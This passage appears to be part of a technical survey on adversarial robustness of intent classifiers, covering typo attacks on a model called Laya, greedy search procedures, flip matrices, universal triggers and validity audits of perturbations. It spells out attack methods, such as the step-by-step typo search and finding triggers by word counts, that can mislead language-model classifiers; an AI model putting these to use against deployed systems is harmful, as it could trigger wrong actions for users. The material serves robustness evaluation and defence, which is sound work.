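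The constant in the formula also differs between intents. It represents the classifier's preference when the text contains no cues, which Brom measured by submitting empty utterances. With five options and no text, a Laya model fine-tuned on Portuguese requests still chose the correct intent 42% of the time, compared with 18% before fine-tuning. In 65.7% of cases, the fine-tuned model chose whichever option had been most frequent in training. A rare intent's margin has to come entirely from its words, but a common intent probably has a positive constant against many rivals, so the classifier may still identify it correctly after typos have destroyed every cue.

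### When cue words interact

Real classifiers do more than add up words. Brom replaced Laya's output stage with one that could only sum the contributions of individual tokens, and accuracy fell by 28.7 points in Portuguese and 31.8 in English.

A formula that includes pairs of words as well as single words fits the classifier's scores much better. Brom divided each utterance into at most eight parts, which were single words if the utterance was short enough, and had the classifier score every possible subset of the parts. For a typical utterance, a formula with one term for each part and one for each pair of parts explained 86% to 93% of the variation in the scores, depending on the model and language.

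The pair terms matter because the classifier may need only one of two words to recognize an intent, or it may need both. If it needs both, removing either one changes the decision, so an attacker has two possible targets instead of one. Intent B's three cues protect it only because any one of them is enough to keep the margin positive.

Brom tested such combinations by planting invented words in Laya's training data. Two of the words indicated a particular intent only when they appeared together. After training, each word alone moved the log-odds of the decision by about 2.4, while their combination contributed about 17. (Log-odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen option.) Destroying either word would remove most of the evidence for that intent.

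Both patterns also occur in ordinary requests. The fine-tuned Laya classified "qual é a diferença horária entre a califórnia e nova york", which asks for the time difference between California and New York, as "datetime convert" with a probability of 0.997. Deleting "horária", the word that makes it a question about time, lowered that probability by 0.995. The model assigned an equally high probability to its classification of "me notificar sobre os eventos no meu calendário", a request for notifications about calendar events, but no single deletion changed that decision.

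A model's initial confidence poorly predicts which of these patterns an utterance follows. Brom deleted each utterance's words in order of importance and recorded how much of the original probability remained as the words were removed. The correlation between this measure and initial confidence ranged from −0.38 to +0.25 across four combinations of model and language.

### Searching for the damaging typo

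An attacker does not need to know which words are cues, because a search can find them from the classifier's output alone. For a single utterance, a greedy search like the one in Brom's audit works as follows:

1. Classify the clean utterance and record the chosen intent.
2. List the permitted typos: replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, drop it, double it, or swap it with the next letter.
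3. Classify each misspelled version and note the probability of the recorded intent.
4. Keep the version in which that probability is lowest.
5. Stop if the decision has changed. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the misspelled version, until the budget runs out.

"Open temperature" has 15 letters. Dropping or doubling one letter at a time gives 30 versions, and swapping adjacent letters within a word gives 13. If every key has about five neighbours, replacing each letter with a neighbouring one adds another 75. Brom measured roughly 12 milliseconds per decision for Laya on a desktop processor, so classifying all of these versions, about 120 in total, would take less than two seconds.

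A greedy search can miss combinations of typos that would succeed. If either of two cue words is enough to identify the intent, misspelling one barely lowers the intent's probability, so the search may put its first typo elsewhere and never try the pair that would have worked. The success rates for two or more typos are therefore lower bounds on what a full search would achieve.

Brom ran the search on 200 MASSIVE requests in each language, against two versions of Laya's multilingual model. One was the model as released, and the other had been fine-tuned on 11,274 Portuguese utterances. In Portuguese, these shares of decisions had changed after each number of typos:

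| Typos allowed | Fine-tuned Laya | Laya as released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 59% | 88% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 96% |

The fine-tuned model changed 55 of its 200 decisions after one typo, 63 more after a second and 37 more after a third. The other 45 stayed the same after all three. The results in English were similar. About a quarter of the requests thus behaved like intent A, but the counts alone are not enough to establish that a lost cue was the reason in each case.

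These figures include all changed decisions, even those that were originally wrong. This makes little difference for the fine-tuned model. With a clean accuracy of 97.3%, it would get about five of the 200 requests wrong, so the attack success rate for one typo must be between about 26% and 28%. The released model was wrong on more than a quarter of clean requests, so some of its changed decisions may have been corrections.

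The attack would probably have succeeded more often with a realistic list of intents, because the four wrong options were drawn at random and usually did not include the wrong intent closest to the correct one.

Confidence gave no useful warning. Among the changed decisions, the median initial probability was 0.9999, and in Portuguese 88% of them had started at 0.99 or higher. Decisions that changed after a single typo had a median of 0.9993, compared with 0.99997 for those that took two. More confident decisions thus held out slightly longer, but the groups overlapped across the whole range. Such confidence is also normal for this model, which gave 896 of 1,000 clean Portuguese requests a probability of at least 0.97. (Acceptance thresholds set on clean text also proved unreliable on text with typos.)

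The probabilities show how large the effect of one letter can be. If the chosen intent has a probability of 0.9993, no other option can have more than 0.0007, so the margin is at least

$$\ln\frac{0.9993}{0.0007} \approx 7.3$$

For at least half of the requests that failed after one typo, that typo removed a margin of this size or more.

The loss of a cue word explains some of these failures better than others. When the lost letter in "open temperature" changed the decision to "play music", the new decision had a probability of only 0.33. An even split among the five options would give each 0.20, so the classifier seems to have had little evidence left. In Portuguese, a request for a groomer that takes only cats failed when "existe" became "exiate". "Existe" means "there is" and is weak evidence for any intent, yet the classifier then chose "play game" with a probability of 0.92. The misspelled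 word probably supplied evidence for the wrong intent, or changed how the model processed the words around it.

Random noise tests offer some further support for the importance of intact words. In Brom's audit, swapping adjacent words, which leaves each word intact, changed almost nothing for any of the models. Typos in 10% of the words cost the fine-tuned Laya 2.9 points in Portuguese and 2.4 in English. Jev, which Brom tested only with random noise, lost 1.1 and 1.4 points. Typos reduced Laya's lead over Jev in Portuguese from 2.3 points to 0.5.

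### Clean accuracy and typos in 41 models

Ganesh and colleagues saw the same contrast in prompted language models. In the 28 models with reasonable clean accuracy, swapping adjacent words cost 2.2 points on average and never more than 6.4. Typos did the most damage, and their effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost to typos | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
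| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% |

The two Qwen models differ in accuracy by more than nine points on clean text but by only one point, or five of the 500 requests, on text with typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost less accuracy, but it started lower and did not end up clearly ahead. A developer who expects many typos would have little reason to prefer either model on accuracy.

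This contrast is also Ganesh and colleagues' main evidence that clean accuracy does not predict robustness to typos, but they do not report a correlation across all 28 models. The DeepSeek model had the lowest clean accuracy of the three, and its number of correct answers fell by half, so the two properties may still be weakly related.

Part of the loss may be unrelated to cue words, because a typo could also lead a prompted model to generate text that matches no intent, even if it had interpreted the request correctly. Ganesh and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

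Neither paper reports typo results for individual intents. Brom gives results by language and model, and attacked only 200 requests, or about three per intent. Ganesh and colleagues report confusions between particular intents only on clean text, where the most common error for 21 of the 41 models was labeling a "play music" request as "music query". Laya's weights and Brom's code are public, so researchers could repeat the search in a larger experiment and group the results by intent.

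### Which texts are easiest to attack

Older studies of other kinds of text had already found that a small edit can change a classifier's label. The single-word attacks by Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, for example, changed the label of most news articles and film reviews, but some texts kept their label under every substitution they tried. This raises the question of whether anyone can predict which texts are vulnerable.

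In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) call a text attackable if a small edit is enough to make a classifier mislabel it. They compared four attack methods on two datasets and four models. A model's uncertainty was not enough to identify the most attackable texts, which agrees with Brom's later finding about confidence. A separate neural network trained to detect attackable texts did much better, even for a model that was not used to train it.

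However, the most attackable texts largely differed between attack methods, so a detector built for one method did not transfer well to another. The most attackable intents may also differ between methods. Differences on single utterances could cancel out within an intent, but they may also persist, because utterances with the same intent often share cue words.

Cue words can also be vulnerable to one kind of edit and not to another. A typo can damage almost any word, while a synonym attack needs a plausible replacement that the classifier handles badly. "Alarm" has few synonyms, so a classifier that relies on it to recognize an intent might withstand word substitution but fail after one typo. "Cancel" has more synonyms, such as "scrap" and "call off", and the classifier's robustness to them depends on whether its training data included those phrasings.

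## How edits push text towards particular intents

When an edit causes a classifier to mislabel an utterance, the harm depends on which intent it predicts instead. A balance enquiry misclassified as "lost card" may lead software to block a working card, while one misclassified as small talk delays the customer by a few seconds. Some intents are wrongly predicted far more often than others, and these are not necessarily the intents whose own utterances are easiest to attack.

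### The flip matrix

A flip matrix counts how often perturbed utterances of each intent end up as each other intent. Each row is a correct intent, and each column is an intent that the classifier chose after the attack. In this invented example, a bank's classifier labelled all 300 utterances correctly before the attack, 100 for each intent:

| Correct intent | Labelled "cancel card" | Labelled "lost card" | Labelled "balance" |
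|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel card | 60 | 36 | 4 |
| Lost card | 8 | 88 | 4 |
| Balance | 3 | 27 | 70 |

The rows show how well each intent withstands the attack. "Cancel card" keeps 60 of its 100 utterances, so its attack success rate is 40%, compared with 30% for "balance" and 12% for "lost card". The columns show which intents the misclassified utterances are assigned to. "Lost card" has the highest robust recall of the three, but it also receives 63 of the 82 errors, so only 88 of the 151 utterances labelled "lost card" after the attack (58%) belong there.

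*Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis* (Medi, Grabinski and Keuper, 2024) measures how strongly a class attracts errors by the share of all errors that land in it. By this measure, "lost card" attracts 77%. The measure understates how strongly fragile classes attract errors, because a class can't receive errors from its own utterances. "Cancel card" received 11 of the 82 errors (13%), but 40 of the 82 came from its own utterances. It received 26% of the remaining 42.

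When there are many intents, each cell of the matrix usually contains too few errors to be informative. CLINC150's 150 intents give 22,350 off-diagonal cells, but the test set has only 4,500 in-scope queries, so most of these cells would be empty even if every query changed intent. Column totals are more informative because they combine errors from many cells. If some intents have more test utterances than others, dividing each row by its total before summing the columns keeps the larger intents from dominating the totals.

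### Unknown words that favour one class

Many older text classifiers read whole words from a fixed dictionary and replaced any other word with a single "unknown" token. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) exploited this weakness with DeepWordBug, an attack described in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It first ranks the words of a text by their influence on the decision, for instance by replacing each one with the unknown token and measuring how far the score falls. It then misspells the highest-ranked words, up to a limit of 30 character edits in the main tests. If "heart" becomes "herat", for example, the network receives only the unknown token. Across eight datasets, the most effective ranking lowered a word-level network's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value.

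The edits reduced accuracy to about 20% on negative texts but only to about 60% on positive ones. With two classes, every misclassified text gets the other label, so the classifier labelled about 80% of negative texts positive and about 40% of positive texts negative. The paper doesn't name the dataset used for this comparison.

The unknown token may explain such a difference. Gao and colleagues found that 70% of the unknown tokens in a set of Enron emails occurred in spam. A network trained on these emails can learn to treat an unknown token as a sign of spam. Misspelling a word then removes the evidence the word carried and adds evidence for spam.

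A rough calculation shows how unequal the effect can be. If spam and ordinary emails contain equal amounts of text, an unknown token is 7/3 times as likely in spam, which adds ln(7/3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds of spam. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence from each word, and each misspelled word had contributed 1.0 to the correct class. Each misspelling then lowers the margin by 1.0 + 0.85 = 1.85 in an ordinary email, but by only 1.0 − 0.85 = 0.15 in a spam email. Starting from a margin of 3, the ordinary email is misclassified after two misspellings, while the spam email is still classified correctly after nineteen.

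The tests with randomly chosen words support this account, although Gao and colleagues do not use them for that purpose. Misspelling random words lowered the word-level network's accuracy by 28.6 points on the Enron emails and by less than 8 on each of the other seven datasets. The Enron emails were the longest texts, averaging 190 words, so 30 edits changed the smallest share of their words. If unknown tokens carried no evidence for either class, random misspellings should have lowered accuracy less on the Enron emails than on the other datasets.

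Despite the bias, misspelling "news" and "thousands" was enough to make the classifier label one loan advertisement as ordinary mail. Gao and colleagues say only that the bias may explain the gap between classes. Their figures for positive and negative texts may also come from a different dataset than the spam analysis.

Subword tokenizers have largely removed this route because they split a misspelled word into fragments instead of replacing it with one shared token. But each fragment has its own associations from training, which may be why "exiate" led to "play game" in Brom's audit. The push towards an intent therefore varies with the word and the typo. This makes it harder to predict than a single token's bias, and some of it may average out over many utterances.

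A single perturbation can still mislead a fine-tuned subword model on many inputs. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, Gao and Oates (2019) added the same small vector to the representation of every token in a fine-tuned BERT. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.9% to 58.5%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The fall towards 50% is consistent with the change pushing most reviews into the same class, but Gao and Oates do not report results by class. Someone who can only type text also can't make this change directly.

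When a typo leaves almost no evidence for any intent, the classifier's prediction depends on its default bias. In Brom's fine-tuned Laya, this bias usually favoured the most frequent option in training, so such typos are likely to push texts towards common intents. Comparing a classifier's predictions on empty texts with the columns of its flip matrix would show how much of the shift towards each intent comes from this bias.

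### Phrases that push many texts the same way

A universal trigger is a fixed word or phrase that pushes many different texts towards one class when someone adds it to them. The earlier case of "online", which made a classifier label business news as technology, is a simple example. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, search for the trigger $t$ that minimises the average loss for a chosen target class $\tilde{y}$:

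$$\arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\right]$$

where $f(t; x)$ is the classifier's output for text $x$ with the trigger in front. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the". It uses gradients to estimate which vocabulary words would lower the loss most on a batch of texts, swaps them in and repeats. Finding the trigger requires the weights of some model, but using it afterwards requires nothing except the phrase.

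Wallace and colleagues report results by class for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They added a single word to the front of the second sentence. The table gives the range over three models, with the loss averaged over the five best triggers for each class:

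| Correct class | Accuracy without a trigger | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% to 90.9% | 88.7 to 90.3 |
| Neutral | 79.7% to 84.6% | 63.7 to 80.9 |
| Contradiction | 84.8% to 86.3% | 8.0 to 19.4 |

Adding "nobody" to the front of a sentence made one model label 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. Some of these labels could be correct, since the added word arguably changes the sentence's meaning. But adding "championship", which negates nothing, reduced all three models' accuracy on entailment to less than 1%.

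To find out why these words work, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each class in the training data. They used pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

The PMI of word $w$ with class $y$ is zero when $w$ is no more common in $y$ than elsewhere. If 90% of a word's occurrences fall in an intent that makes up 10% of the data, its PMI with that intent is ln 9, or about 2.2. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and used high-PMI words directly as triggers. "No", "tv" and "naked" reduced one model's accuracy on entailment to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Anyone with similar training data could therefore find effective triggers by counting words.

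Contradiction pairs held up better, and Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because a trigger can't easily induce a prediction of entailment. Their models tended to predict entailment when the two sentences shared many words, and a fixed trigger can't create that overlap because it has to work for every pair. An ordinary intent classifier lacks this protection because it reads only one text. A typed decision model compares the utterance with an option's description, but the descriptions are often the same in every call. An attacker who knows them could copy their words into a trigger, though whether this would work is untested.

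Triggers do not always favour one direction. When Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their search on film reviews, three-word triggers lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1% on positive reviews and from 86.6% to 23.6% on negative ones. Without such a filter, the results are hard to interpret. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies as low as 4% and 12% in the two directions, but with triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A person who saw that phrase before a favourable review might well call the whole text negative. Tests on intents need a similar filter, because adding "cancel" to a balance enquiry can change the request.

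Later work found that word counts do not explain the triggers for every network design. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked small networks of three designs. Triggers for the two older designs, convolutional networks and LSTMs, were mostly words typical of the target class. For example, the triggers that pushed news articles towards "business" included "Qtr", which occurred 63 times, 62 of them in business news. Triggers for self-attention networks, the design on which BERT builds, had little connection with the target class. None of the five film-review words with the highest PMI had any effect on the self-attention network.

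The success of the searched triggers also varied. On news, they moved 100% of texts to "business" in a convolutional network without pretrained word representations, 30% in an LSTM and 2% in a self-attention network. With representations from BERT, no attack moved more than 6% of texts in any network. On film reviews, the triggers succeeded every time against self-attention networks with an older kind of pretrained word representation. Li and colleagues chose one target class per task, so their results can't show whether some classes are easier to reach than others. They also froze the pretrained parts, whereas developers usually fine-tune the whole intent classifier.

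### The fallback intent as a destination

An edit can also send an utterance to the fallback intent, and how this happens depends on the classifier's design. Some classifiers have out-of-scope as an additional class with its own training examples. Others choose it whenever they are too uncertain. For example, *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) treats the rejection of an uncertain input as an out-of-scope label. Under such a rule, an edit that only destroys cue words sends the utterance to the fallback intent without raising any other intent's score.

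Not every damaged text goes to the fallback, because classifiers give many wrong answers with high confidence. With a threshold of 0.5, Brom's misspelling of "open temperature" would have gone to the fallback, since "play music" had a probability of only 0.33. The request with "exiate" would still have gone to "play game", which had a probability of 0.92. In DeepWordBug's attack on the Enron emails, 90% of the successful misspellings led to a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.9. *DROID* (2025), which proposes another out-of-scope detector, describes rules based on softmax confidence as brittle even without an attacker.

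Larson and colleagues consider a wrong fallback less serious than assigning an out-of-scope query to a supported intent, because a customer who gets the fallback response can rephrase the request, while the other error produces a completely wrong response. They also found that training data affects how readily a classifier uses the fallback. Adding more out-of-scope examples to the training set raised the share of out-of-scope queries that BERT recognised from 40.3% to 59.2%, while accuracy on the supported intents fell by only 0.2 points.

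More recent systems recognise more out-of-scope queries. The classifier in *Agentic Clustering* chooses from a list of described categories, including an out-of-scope option for texts "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". It assigned 891 of CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope queries to that option, along with 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones. One of those 96 was "sorry i missed that", a request to repeat something, which the classifier treated as an apology. The system found its categories itself by clustering, so the comparison with BERT is only approximate. All these figures are for unperturbed text.

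Texts that resemble a supported intent without belonging to it are hard to classify. CLINC150 contains many, partly because Larson and colleagues kept queries that crowd workers had written for a supported intent but that did not fit it. Even the dataset's own labels for such texts are doubtful. *Agentic Clustering* found "give me the weather forecast for today" among the out-of-scope queries, although the dataset has a weather intent. It also found three queries about a lost school report card under "report lost card". Some apparent flips into or out of the fallback are therefore labeling errors.

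Producing such texts on purpose is also difficult. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) describes an attempt to create near misses by having GPT-4 negate ordinary requests. For example, "Are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta" became "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which has the same intent. The team therefore wrote negated versions of the intents by hand and had the model rewrite each request to match one.

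Another approach creates hard examples inside the network. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) takes the encoded forms $h_a$ and $h_b$ of two utterances with different intents and mixes them:

$$h = \lambda h_a + (1 - \lambda) h_b, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Training then treats $h$ as out-of-scope. Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues also train on synthetic outliers, together with real phrases from other domains, in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024). On BANKING77, they report F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) up to 24% higher than those of earlier methods for unknown intents and 16% higher for known ones.

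This kind of training places the fallback between the supported intents, so a perturbed utterance that leaves its own intent may reach the fallback before it reaches a neighbouring intent. That would usually be the safer error. But where intents overlap, the classifier could send ordinary requests to the fallback, since a point halfway between "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up" may represent a normal request for one of them.

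### Weak sources and easy destinations

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier chooses any wrong intent, which requires some intent to score higher than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier chooses one particular intent $t$, so the score $z_t$ must exceed the scores of all other intents, including the correct one. A targeted attack is therefore never easier than an untargeted one with the same permitted edits.

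An untargeted attack stops at the first wrong intent it finds, so the resulting flip matrix doesn't show which other intents the attack could have reached. If 27 balance enquiries were misclassified as "lost card", a different typo might have turned some of them into "cancel card". A complete matrix requires a separate targeted attack for each ordered pair of intents, of which BANKING77 has 5,852.

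With that caution, the invented bank example shows how the best starting point depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants any error should start from "cancel card", the least robust intent. One who wants the classifier to choose "cancel card" should start from "lost card", which has 8 successes in the "cancel card" column against 3 for "balance", even though "lost card" is the most robust intent overall.

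With only two classes, the weakest source and the easiest destination always differ, because one class's errors all go to the other. With three or more, they may be the same class, depending on why the errors occur. Suppose an utterance of intent A and one of intent B each have a margin of 1.5 over the other intent, and a typo lowers a margin by 1. Both utterances are still classified correctly. If training has added 1 to B's score on every text, A's margin falls to 0.5 and the typo gets A's utterance misclassified as B, while B's margin rises to 2.5. A general preference for B therefore makes it both a strong source and an easy destination. Overlap between A and B instead lowers both margins. If both fall to 0.5, the typo gets both utterances misclassified, so each intent is a weak source and an easy destination for the other.

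Medi and colleagues attacked robust CIFAR-10 image classifiers and found that "deer" images were classified correctly least often, while misclassified images from other classes were most often labelled "cat". In a separate targeted attack on one model, it was also easier to push images towards "cat" than towards "deer". They suggest that cat images vary so much that the class boundary can be reached from almost anywhere. If so, it could also be easy to push text towards broad intents.

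Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, found the opposite relation in one CIFAR-10 model. They counted how many steps an attack needed to move images out of each class and how often the model assigned attacked images to each class. The classes that attracted the most errors tended to be the least robust, as overlap would predict. This also fits better with the results of Tian and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues, where the weakest class was usually "cat". Medi and colleagues do not explain why "deer" came last in their tests.

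It is unclear which pattern is more common among intents. A classifier trained on very uneven data probably over-predicts its common intents, while one with many near-duplicate intents probably makes more errors in both directions. Comparing each intent's row with its column would show which pattern is more common.

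## Measuring the robustness of each intent

The robust recalls of two intents are comparable only if the attack was equally thorough on both and the altered utterances kept their correct intents. A test that fails these conditions may still rank whole classifiers sensibly, because its flaws affect every classifier in the same way. Methods built for ranking classifiers therefore need some adaptation before they can be used to compare intents.

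### A test protocol

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, propose a protocol for whole classifiers. Adapted to single intents, it has five steps:

1. Choose the perturbations from the threat, such as careless typing or a deliberate attempt to trigger a wrong action.
2. Fix the perturbation budget before looking at any results.
3. Attack every intent with the same search and equal effort.
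4. Have people check whether the altered utterances kept their intent.
5. Compute robust recall for each intent, counting only edits that passed the check.

Chen and colleagues match perturbations to threats by grouping them according to who would produce them. Ordinary users choose synonyms and change word endings, attackers append irrelevant sentences, and both make typos. Each kind of perturbation needs its own set of robust recalls, because the weakest intent can differ between kinds.

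They also score each type of perturbation in two ways. The average score is the share of altered versions that the classifier gets right. The worst-case score counts a text only if the classifier gets every version right, as robust recall does. They made at least 100 versions of each of 1,000 film-review sentences by adding random typos to 5% of the characters. RoBERTa-base, an encoder similar to BERT, scored 95.3% on the clean sentences, 90.1% on average with typos and 35.5% in the worst case. The average score is more relevant to typos made by careless users, and the worst-case score to an attacker who can keep trying.

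The worst-case score depends heavily on the number of versions tested per utterance. If each version has a random typo and independently has a 95% chance of being classified correctly, the chance that all versions are classified correctly is 60% for ten versions and only 0.6% for 100. Every intent therefore needs the same number of versions per utterance.

### Equal budgets and equal effort

Two intents can rank differently in robustness depending on whether the attack budget is a number of words or a percentage of each utterance. Suppose one intent has five-word utterances, another has twenty-word utterances, and each utterance contains two cue words, either of which is enough to identify the intent. If the attacker may destroy one word, neither intent fails. If the attacker may destroy 20% of the words, the short utterances still lose only one word, but the long ones lose four, including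 both cues, so only the long utterances fail.

The right budget depends on the threat. Careless typing produces errors roughly in proportion to length, which favours a percentage. A fixed count is more realistic for an attacker who can risk only one odd-looking word. Percentages also work poorly for very short texts. Ten percent of a seven-word request is less than one word, so rounding down exempts the request from the attack, while rounding up raises the budget to 14%. Reporting results under both budgets, along with the average length of each intent's utterances, would show how much of a gap in robustness between intents depends on this choice.

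Query limits can create a similar false gap. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie et al., 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, allowed each of twelve attack methods at most 500 queries per text. The same cap covers a smaller share of the possible edits to a longer text. At its first step, the greedy typo search described earlier has to test about 120 versions of "open temperature", but about 780 versions of a twenty-word utterance with 100 letters. A cap of 500 would stop the search on the longer utterance before it finished that step, so intents with long utterances would look more robust than they are.

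In TCAB, the attack method IGA succeeded on 52% to 64% of texts in four datasets but on none in the other two, one of which consists of long film reviews. The cap is a plausible reason, although Asthana and colleagues did not test this. A tester can check whether the cap affects the results by doubling it and seeing whether any intent's robust recall falls further.

A more sophisticated search is not always stronger. In Chen and colleagues' film-review test, a search that put typos only in the words that most influenced the classifier left a worst-case score of 66.3%, compared with 35.5% for random typos, probably because it explored fewer edits. It is therefore safer to run several searches on every utterance and count the utterance as broken if any of them succeeds.

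Choosing target intents at random can also make the effort unequal across intents. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) tests classifiers on CLINC150, BANKING77 and another intent dataset, HWU64, by adding another intent's keywords to an utterance or replacing the utterance's own keywords with them. For each CLINC150 intent, the method takes these keywords from three other intents chosen at random. The test is harder when one of the three is a near-duplicate of the original intent than when all three are unrelated to it. Using all the other intents, or always the most similar ones, would remove this randomness.

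Many studies attack only texts that the classifier initially gets right, which saves effort but can make comparing attack success rates between intents misleading. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 utterances right for intent A and 50 of 100 for intent B, and an attack then causes errors on 38 of the 95 and 15 of the 50. The attack success rate is 40% for A and 30% for B, which makes A look weaker, but robust recall, the share of all 100 utterances still classified correctly under attack, is 57% for A and 35% for B. The 50 attacked utterances of B are also probably its easiest.

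### Edits that change the true intent

Replacing one word can change an utterance's intent, as when "cancel the alarm" becomes "pause the alarm" or "switch on the lights" becomes "switch off the lights". An automatic test that expects the original label counts the classifier's correct new label as an error, which makes the "lights on" intent look less robust than it is. The risk is much greater for intents whose opposite differs by a single word. Swapping in another intent's keywords, as *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* does, is especially risky because those keywords may be what makes an utterance belong to the other intent.

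Searching makes the problem worse, because an attack keeps the edits that change the prediction, and a good classifier changes its prediction when the true intent changes. Suppose that 5% of an attack's substitutions change the true intent, that the classifier predicts the new intent in 90% of these cases, and that it misclassifies 2% of utterances when the substitution preserves the intent. Out of 1,000 substitutions, 45 then appear to succeed because the intent changed and 19 because the classifier failed, so about 70% of the apparent successes are invalid. This share rises as the classifier improves.

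Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge word substitutions from four attacks on news and review classifiers. TextFooler and PWWS choose replacements from lists of related words, while BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to find words that fit the context. For each attack, raters saw 100 substitutions within a short piece of text and rated how far they agreed that each change preserved the meaning, on a seven-point scale where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

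| Attack | Success rate on news | Substitutions rated above 5 | Estimated valid share of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85% | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65% | 13% | just under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79% | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 14% | 3% | about 1% |

The estimates in the last column are lower than the ratings because most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every change in it is valid. If a share $q$ of single substitutions is valid and an attack changes $i$ words with probability $p(i)$, the valid share is approximately

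$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, this is 24% for attacks that change one word, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. The formula assumes that substitutions are independent, which Hauser and colleagues expect to make the estimates too generous. For short utterances in which an attack may change only one word, the ratings of single substitutions are more relevant than the last column.

Automatic similarity filters did not solve the problem. BAE received the lowest ratings even though it accepted a sentence only if the cosine similarity between its encoding and the original's was at least 0.936. Comparing individual words had more effect. When Hauser and colleagues required each replacement to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word, the success rate on news fell from 65% to 16% for PWWS and from 79% to 21% for BERT-Attack. TextFooler already had this requirement, so the threshold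 alone is not enough.

Other evaluations give far more favourable figures. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a study of 170 film reviews, 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks kept the review's original sentiment, compared with 82% to 86% for three other automatic attacks. When people were told to substitute words while preserving the meaning, only 58% of their successful attacks kept the sentiment.

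Hauser and colleagues asked whether a change preserved the meaning of the surrounding text, whereas Mozes and colleagues had raters judge the sentiment of the whole altered review. A film review can remain negative after several of its words change meaning. An altered request also has to keep its label, but a seven-word request has few other words to preserve it. The share of word substitutions that are valid for intents could therefore be nearer to the low figures, particularly when the attack changes a cue word.

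Whether an attacked text keeps its label also depends on the type of classification. Asthana and colleagues had five raters judge each of 5,581 attacked texts, and 67.6% kept their label overall. The share was between 48% and 52% on the three sentiment datasets but about 81% on the three abuse datasets. One attack on a sentiment text replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which reversed the judgement. If validity can differ by 30 points between tasks, it could differ as much between intents. The figure for film reviews was 52%, far below that of Mozes and colleagues, so text length cannot explain all of the disagreement. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that such rates depend on the instructions, the raters and the data, and that the field has no standard settings.

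Typos are much less likely than synonyms to change the correct label. Chen and colleagues had three people assess 50 successful attacks for each type of perturbation at each budget. When the attack changed 5% of the words, the raters accepted all the typos of the kind ordinary users make, but only 44% of the synonyms. At 30%, they still accepted all of these typos but only 20% of the synonyms. A robustness gap between intents is therefore less likely to come from changed labels when the attack adds a few typos than when it substitutes words.

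### Auditing validity by intent

The audit needs a sample from each intent, because an average validity rate can't correct the robust recall of a single one. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) offers a partial model. It concerns software that turns requests about a computing service into measurable targets, and it rewrites 716 requests in three ways each. A reviewer checked all the versions of 100 requests, drawn in nearly equal numbers from five levels of valid request and several categories of faulty ones, and found that 95% kept the correct answer. The rate could be much lower for attacks that search for errors, which these rewrites did not, so an audit of an attack has to sample its successes.

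For each intent, raters should see a mix of successfully attacked and unaltered utterances and choose the intent of each without seeing the original label or the classifier's prediction. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) similarly compares people's accuracy on original and attacked texts. The unaltered utterances are needed because people may disagree about overlapping intents even before an attack. If raters often confuse "failed top-up" with "reverted top-up" on clean text, their disagreement about an altered query does not prove that the edit changed its intent.

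The results can change a comparison completely. In this invented example, both intents have 100 test utterances:

| | "Lights on" | "Weather" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 95 | 95 |
| Changed by the attack | 45 | 20 |
| Measured robust recall | 50% | 75% |
| Valid share of the changes | 40% | 90% |
| Valid changes | 18 | 18 |
| Robust recall without invalid changes | 77% | 77% |

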